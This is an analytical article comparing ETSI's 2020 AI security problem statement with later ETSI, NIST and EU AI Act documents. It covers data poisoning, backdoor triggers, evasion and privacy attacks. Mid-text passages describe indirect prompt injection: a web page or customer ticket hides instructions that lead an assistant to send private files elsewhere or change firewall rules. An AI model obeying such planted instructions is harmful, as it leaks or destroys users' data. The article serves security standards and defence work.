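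The term "model poisoning" is also confusing because others use it differently. In federated learning, several organisations train models on their own data and combine the results, so that none of them has to share its records. If ten hospitals do this by averaging their parameters, one dishonest hospital can shift an average by 1 by changing its own contribution by 10. The ETSI group calls this algorithm poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues call it model poisoning, and also use that term more generally for direct changes to a model's parameters. A supplier who promises protection against "model poisoning" could therefore mean secure file storage or checks on every participant's contribution.

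Some systems keep training after release, and attackers have exploited this. Microsoft's Tay, the chatbot that trolls corrupted in 2016, learned from its conversations with the public, so the same messages were both its input and its training data. Vassilev and colleagues list it as the first real-world example of poisoning. They also describe attackers who sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious messages would get through. The phase test still works if "training" means any moment when the model learns, but its phases then no longer match separate stages in a lifecycle.

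Indirect prompt injection is now a more important gap. The group does not name it, and ETSI did not add it to the attack classes when it reissued the text in January 2025. ETSI's later standard EN 304 223 does cover it, according to arc42's *ETSI EN 304 223*. In this attack, the attacker hides instructions in something an AI system will read. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, and the page contains text telling the assistant to send the user's private files elsewhere. Vassilev and colleagues trace the weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel, a flaw long familiar from databases.

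Indirect prompt injection fits the definition of evasion, because the attacker changes an input while the system is in use and leaves the model untouched. But a defender who prepared only for the ETSI group's examples of evasion would miss it. Those examples are slight changes to an image that lead to a wrong label, and the group's defences are based on them. Formal verification, for instance, needs a set limit on how much the input can change, and there is no comparably simple limit on what a web page might contain. An injection can also do more damage than a wrong answer, since an assistant with access to email or files can leak or delete them. And it is the victim who supplies the web page to the assistant, which the attacker may never have touched.

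Researchers also disagree about how to classify attacks on retrieval-augmented generation, a technique in which a system looks up documents before answering. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) lists this technique beside pretraining and fine-tuning as a target for poisoning. The term fits in that a false document corrupts the system's data. But the model reads the document only when it answers a question, so the attack would count as an input attack under the ETSI group's test.

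### Membership inference and model inversion

The group defines two privacy attacks in its clause on deployment but does not place them in any of the four classes. It says only that they are "highly related" to reverse engineering.

Membership inference means finding out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. This can be harmful even if the attacker already has the record. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a rare disease, learning that a neighbour's record was in the training data reveals the neighbour's diagnosis. Such attacks are possible because models tend to make smaller errors on examples they were trained on.

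The ETSI group defines model inversion as starting from a prediction and finding the input that produced it. Most other writers define it differently. Tramèr and colleagues describe it as inferring information about the training data, and Vassilev and colleagues as reconstructing typical examples of a class in that data. Under ETSI's definition, an attacker who sees a face recognition system answer "Maria" would try to recover the photograph that someone had just submitted, which threatens the person using the system. Under the more common definition, the attacker would start with the name and try to produce a face like those in Maria's training photographs, which threatens the people whose pictures the developers collected.

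The group probably just worded its definition badly, because it introduces inversion as a matter of "training dataset confidentiality", which fits only the second meaning. ETSI still kept the sentence in January 2025.

The problem statement puts attacks that expose training data and attacks that extract the model in a single class, reverse engineering. Separating them would have helped, because they need different defences. For example, differential privacy adds carefully measured randomness to limit how much anyone can learn about a single record. Vassilev and colleagues explain that this strictly limits membership inference but gives no guarantee against model extraction, since it protects the data and not the model.

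### Comparison with NIST's taxonomies

NIST published taxonomies before and after the ETSI report. The ETSI group knew of the 2019 draft, NIST IR 8269, but did not adopt its arrangement.

| | NIST IR 8269 (draft, 2019) | GR SAI 004 (2020) | NIST AI 100-2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks sorted by | Target, technique and attacker's knowledge | When the attacker acts; for reverse engineering, the aim | Type of AI, stage, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge |
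| Harm | A separate heading for consequences | Confidentiality, integrity and availability at each lifecycle stage | Availability, integrity and privacy, plus misuse for generative AI |
| Defences | A separate heading | Scattered advice | Set out for each class of attack |

In AI 100-2, Vassilev and colleagues treat backdoors as a kind of poisoning. They agree with the ETSI group about the timing and note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data, but they don't think this calls for a separate class. They group model extraction, membership inference and data reconstruction under privacy, and give indirect prompt injection its own entry.

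The drawback of NIST's approach is repetition. Its index for generative AI lists indirect prompt injection three times, under availability, integrity and privacy, because an attacker can use it against all three. This is useful to an engineer who wants to know what an attack could damage. ETSI's test is easier to remember, and an engineer can use it to quickly find the stage where somebody interfered if the system has a clear boundary between learning and use.

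## What later ETSI and international documents took from the report

Many documents on AI security describe much the same attacks as GR SAI 004, but this is weak evidence that they drew on it, because they could all have used the same research. A citation is much stronger evidence. Shared authors or institutions fall in between, because they make influence plausible but don't show what a document took from the report. By these standards, the report clearly influenced ETSI's own explanatory documents, but there is much less evidence that it influenced the requirements ETSI published later or anything outside ETSI.

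### From threats to defences

ETSI published *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Mitigation Strategy Report* (GR SAI 005) in 2021, three months after the problem statement. The group set out to survey defences against the threats "as discussed in ETSI GR SAI 004", so it took its list of problems from the earlier report.

The group also reorganized that list by when the attacks happen. It classifies poisoning and backdoors as training attacks, which happen while developers are still building the model, and evasion and reverse engineering as inference attacks, which happen after deployment. It splits reverse engineering into model stealing and data extraction.

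| Attack | Type | Defences that change the model | Defences that leave the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training | Improve the data, remove suspicious data, block poisoning during training | Restore outputs |
| Backdoor | Training | Improve the data, remove suspicious data, detect triggers, restore the model | Detect or deactivate triggers, detect backdoors |
| Evasion | Inference | Preprocess data, harden the model, evaluate its robustness | Detect adversarial inputs, restore inputs or outputs |
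| Model stealing | Inference | Manage intellectual property | Limit queries, detect theft, obscure outputs, fingerprint the model |
| Data extraction | Inference | Build privacy into the data or the training | Limit queries, obscure confidence scores |

Splitting reverse engineering was an improvement. Limiting queries helps against both model stealing and data extraction, but most of the other defences differ.

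Backdoors fit the new arrangement less well because the attacker has to act at both stages. Some defences in the table, such as deactivating a trigger, also work on inputs that arrive while the model is in use.

The last two columns matter when an engineer can't change the model. A carmaker may be unable to retrain the classifier in cars it has already sold, but it might still be able to screen the classifier's input images. In one sentence, the group says that if nobody can update a deployed model, "model-enhancement mitigations are the only mitigations possible". Those mitigations change the model, so the group evidently meant the opposite.

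The group also narrowed the meaning of poisoning. In GR SAI 004, a poisoner can make the deployed model behave in any way they want, and the lifecycle table treats corrupted data as an integrity problem during acquisition and curation. In GR SAI 005, a poisoner aims to make a model worse on a broad set of inputs, which the group calls an attack on availability "as described in" the earlier report. This definition covers an attack that makes a spam filter misclassify so much mail that nobody can use it, but not one that makes a classifier misread only stop signs.

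The group discusses such targeted poisoning and suggests measuring accuracy for each class separately. Suppose a classifier recognises 50 equally common signs, and poisoning makes it misread every stop sign. Its overall accuracy falls by at most 2 percentage points, which a tester might overlook, but its accuracy on stop signs falls to zero.

Another defence is to find the poisoned data and remove it. A method called RONI ("reject on negative impact") trains the model with and without each data point, and discards points that make it perform worse. For 10,000 emails, this means roughly 10,000 rounds of training. A later method groups the data by source and tests each group as a whole. If 100 sources each supplied 100 of the emails, about 100 rounds are enough, but the defender needs accurate records of which source supplied each email.

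The methods in ETSI's survey of mitigation strategies came from academic research. GR SAI 004 is one of 96 entries in the survey's reference list, and ETSI took from it a set of threats to defend against and the idea of testing a model both functionally and adversarially. ETSI reissued the survey in July 2024 as TR 104 222, *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report*. Its statement of scope still cites GR SAI 004, which ETSI replaced six months later.

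### Shared definitions and copied text

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Data Supply Chain Security* (GR SAI 002, 2021) also lists GR SAI 004 among its references and uses the same definitions of AI, confidentiality, integrity and availability. GR SAI 004 warns that an attacker who can "introduce incorrect, or incorrectly labelled, data into the data set" can disrupt the learning process. GR SAI 002 repeats the warning in almost the same words, but replaces "into the data set" with "into the model training process".

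The group then distinguished attackers who add malicious records to a training set from those who alter existing records or only their labels. It left out data theft, which it considered a traditional security problem. This agrees with the 2020 table, which has no confidentiality entry for collecting or curating data.

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology* (GR SAI 001, 2022) relies on the problem statement even more. In computing, an ontology is a formal description of the things in a field and how they relate. The group adopted the terms in GR SAI 004 instead of writing a glossary, repeated the report's descriptions of four kinds of machine learning, and reprinted its lifecycle diagram.

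The group fitted the attacks described in the 2020 report into an older ETSI classification of security threats. Manipulation is a type of threat in that classification, and corrupting information is a type of manipulation, so data poisoning belongs under corrupting information. A plain classification records only that one thing is a type of another, so it can't easily show that someone may have to pose as an authorised supplier before corrupting a training set. An ontology can include that kind of relationship.

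The group also described a way to compare threats, which the problem statement lacked. In an established ETSI method, risk is an attack's impact multiplied by its likelihood, and likelihood depends on the attacker's knowledge and access. GR SAI 004 grades attackers only by their knowledge. Suppose impact and likelihood are each scored from 1 to 3. A severe attack (3) that only trusted staff could carry out (1) scores 3, while a moderate attack (2) that any customer could try (3) scores 6, so the second should get attention first.

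ETSI updated the ontology in March 2025 as TS 104 050, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions*. The update no longer has a separate clause on risk assessment, but it still uses the problem statement's terms and definition of AI, now through the replacement, TR 104 221. TS 104 050 lists TR 104 221 as an informative reference, a category that ETSI's standard wording describes as unnecessary for applying a document, but adds that this reference is "essential for understanding the scope" of the specification. This is probably the highest standing that any later ETSI document gives the problem statement, because a Technical Specification can contain requirements.

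The same committee didn't always use its own work. Its June 2025 report on telecoms, *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* (TR 104 051), cites neither GR SAI 004 nor TR 104 221 among its 11 references. The report takes its classes of attack from NIST, whose list includes prompt injection.

That may well be the reason for the choice. The committee describes how a telecoms company might use ordinary machine learning to detect a new threat, and generative AI to write and deploy firewall rules against it. It also mentions customers' trouble tickets as a source of data for AI models. If a system that could change firewall rules also read those tickets, someone might hide instructions for it in a ticket. Neither edition of the problem statement names this attack.

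### The 2025 edition

ETSI's Technical Committee on Securing AI (TC SAI) took over the industry group's work programme in December 2023 and began to reissue its reports. *Polish presidency AI workshop* (Cadzow, 2025) lists new editions, including the problem statement and the reports on mitigation, security testing and the data supply chain. Scott Cadzow's consultancy helped to found the original group.

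TR 104 221, the new problem statement, still contains no requirements. Most of the changes are additions.

| Subject | December 2020 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | ETSI's own | The same, compared with the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system |
| Lifecycle | Eight stages | Nine stages, with "results" added before updates |
| Testing | Functional and adversarial | The same, plus the AI Act's testing rules for high-risk systems |
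| Practical attacks | "Less common" | Increasingly observed |
| Classes of attack | Four | The same four, almost word for word |
| Real-world cases | Six | The same six |

The "results" stage has no row in the table of security problems and no clause of its own, so ETSI never explains what could go wrong there. One obvious risk is that a program acts on a model's output without checking it, for example by running code the model wrote.

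ETSI overstates how closely its definition of AI matches the AI Act's. It calls the two consistent, provided that the tasks a system performs can influence physical or virtual environments. But the Act also requires a system to infer from its input how to generate an output, and to be designed for some level of autonomy. ETSI's definition requires only that people would call the task intelligent if a human did it, so a program that follows a fixed list of tax rules might meet that definition but not the Act's.

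The new sentence about practical attacks refers particularly to generative AI and to impersonation, such as deepfakes. ETSI supports the claim that these attacks will grow by citing the EU cybersecurity agency's forecast of threats in 2030. This mainly concerns people using AI to do harm, and gives little indication of whether poisoning or evasion had become common. ETSI also kept the line that many theoretical attacks "are of academic interest only". Both statements can be true, but the committee added no new cases to help readers tell which attacks had been used outside research.

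Other passages also suggest a light edit. The clause on reverse engineering still introduces a study with "More recently, in 2018", and the bibliography still lists NIST's 2019 draft taxonomy but not the much fuller one NIST had since published. The committee also introduced new mistakes. It expanded CCS, the name of a computer security conference, as "Cascading Style Sheet", and wrote that "explainability" and "explicability" have a common "entomology" instead of "etymology". The new edition shows that ETSI wanted to keep the text in its catalogue, but it is poor evidence that anyone had reconsidered the classes of attack.

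### The European Standard

ETSI's main requirements for AI security are in EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, which it adopted on 8 December 2025. The standard has 13 principles in five phases and, unlike the problem statement, uses the mandatory "shall".

| Phase | Principles | Nearest stages in GR SAI 004 |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1–4: awareness of threats, design for security, risk management, human responsibility | Model design |
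| Secure development | 5–9: protecting assets, infrastructure, supply chain, documentation, testing | Data acquisition, data curation, software build, training, testing |
| Secure deployment | 10: communication with users and other people affected | Deployment |
| Secure maintenance | 11–12: updates, monitoring | Updates |
| Secure end of life | 13: disposal of data and models | None |

Neither GR SAI 004 nor TR 104 221 is among the standard's 25 references. ETSI cites NIST's taxonomy of attacks and the guidelines on secure AI development that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in 2023. Those guidelines cover design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance, and the standard's phases resemble them much more closely than the eight stages in GR SAI 004.

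The text came from the UK government's voluntary AI Cyber Security Code of Practice of January 2025. ETSI published the same principles that April as a Technical Specification, TS 104 223, and later turned them into a European Standard. This probably explains the missing citation, since a committee that adopts another body's text may well keep its references too.

The NCSC did help found the group that wrote the problem statement, and it also worked on the Code. Its staff would have known the 2020 report, which quite possibly influenced their thinking. But the standard differs from the report on several points where borrowing would be easy to see.

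The standard differs from the report on model design, where the report found only generic problems. It devotes a whole phase to secure design, although many of its principles would suit any software. It also differs on indirect prompt injection, which its introduction names as a risk that sets AI apart from traditional software. ETSI kept the report's definition of model inversion in January 2025, but in December it adopted the more common meaning, which concerns the training data. As a result, two documents from the same committee define the attack differently.

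ETSI gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and to withdraw any conflicting national standards. Slovenia, for example, adopted ETSI's text as SIST EN 304 223 V2.1.1:2026. National adoption gives buyers and regulators a common document to refer to, but it doesn't oblige companies to comply. The standard doesn't apply to academics who build systems purely for research and will not deploy them.

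Two companion documents are meant to help people use the standard. TR 104 128 gives examples of how to implement it, and TS 104 216 explains how to assess whether an AI system conforms. Assessors need such guidance because a requirement to conduct appropriate testing, for instance, doesn't specify how much testing is appropriate. The problem statement had called for standard methods of adversarial testing and formal verification, but a conformity assessment covers much more, and the shared interest in testing doesn't establish that the problem statement led to TS 104 216.

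### Links outside ETSI

In 2023 ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published a report on standards for the cybersecurity of AI. Cadzow, one of its authors, links it to ETSI's group. The report covered confidentiality, integrity and availability along with the broader idea of trustworthy AI, a range similar to that of GR SAI 004. But the three security properties are far older than either document, and ETSI's group itself cited the guidelines for trustworthy AI that the European Commission's expert group published in 2019. The aims also differed, since ENISA wanted to find out how standards could support the draft AI Act, while ETSI's group was describing how attacks work.

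Most of the documented borrowing between ETSI and other standards bodies is by ETSI. The 2025 threat ontology relies on ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard of AI terms, and EN 304 223 explains how its phases correspond to the lifecycle in that standard. In the telecoms report, ETSI cites specifications from 3GPP, the partnership that develops mobile network standards, and expects to align its work with three 3GPP working groups. The 2020 problem statement lists four AI groups at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), but only as examples of work on AI ethics and applications. ISO/IEC 27090 concerns security threats to AI systems, so some overlap with the attacks ETSI describes is unavoidable and doesn't by itself show that the standard borrowed from ETSI.

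Article 15 of the EU AI Act is similar to ETSI's list, but the similarity does not show that lawmakers drew on GR SAI 004. The article requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. The European Commission's draft of April 2021, published four months after GR SAI 004, already named data poisoning and adversarial examples. But researchers had used both terms for years, and NIST's 2019 draft taxonomy was available to both lawmakers and ETSI.

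The details also count against direct borrowing. Article 15 does not name backdoors, one of ETSI's four classes. In the Act, "model poisoning" means tampering with pre-trained components that a developer uses in training, such as a downloaded network that the carmaker adapts to Belgian signs. In GR SAI 004, it means replacing the finished model with another. ETSI kept its own meaning when it added references to the Act in 2025, so a company that follows both documents has to check which meaning each one uses.
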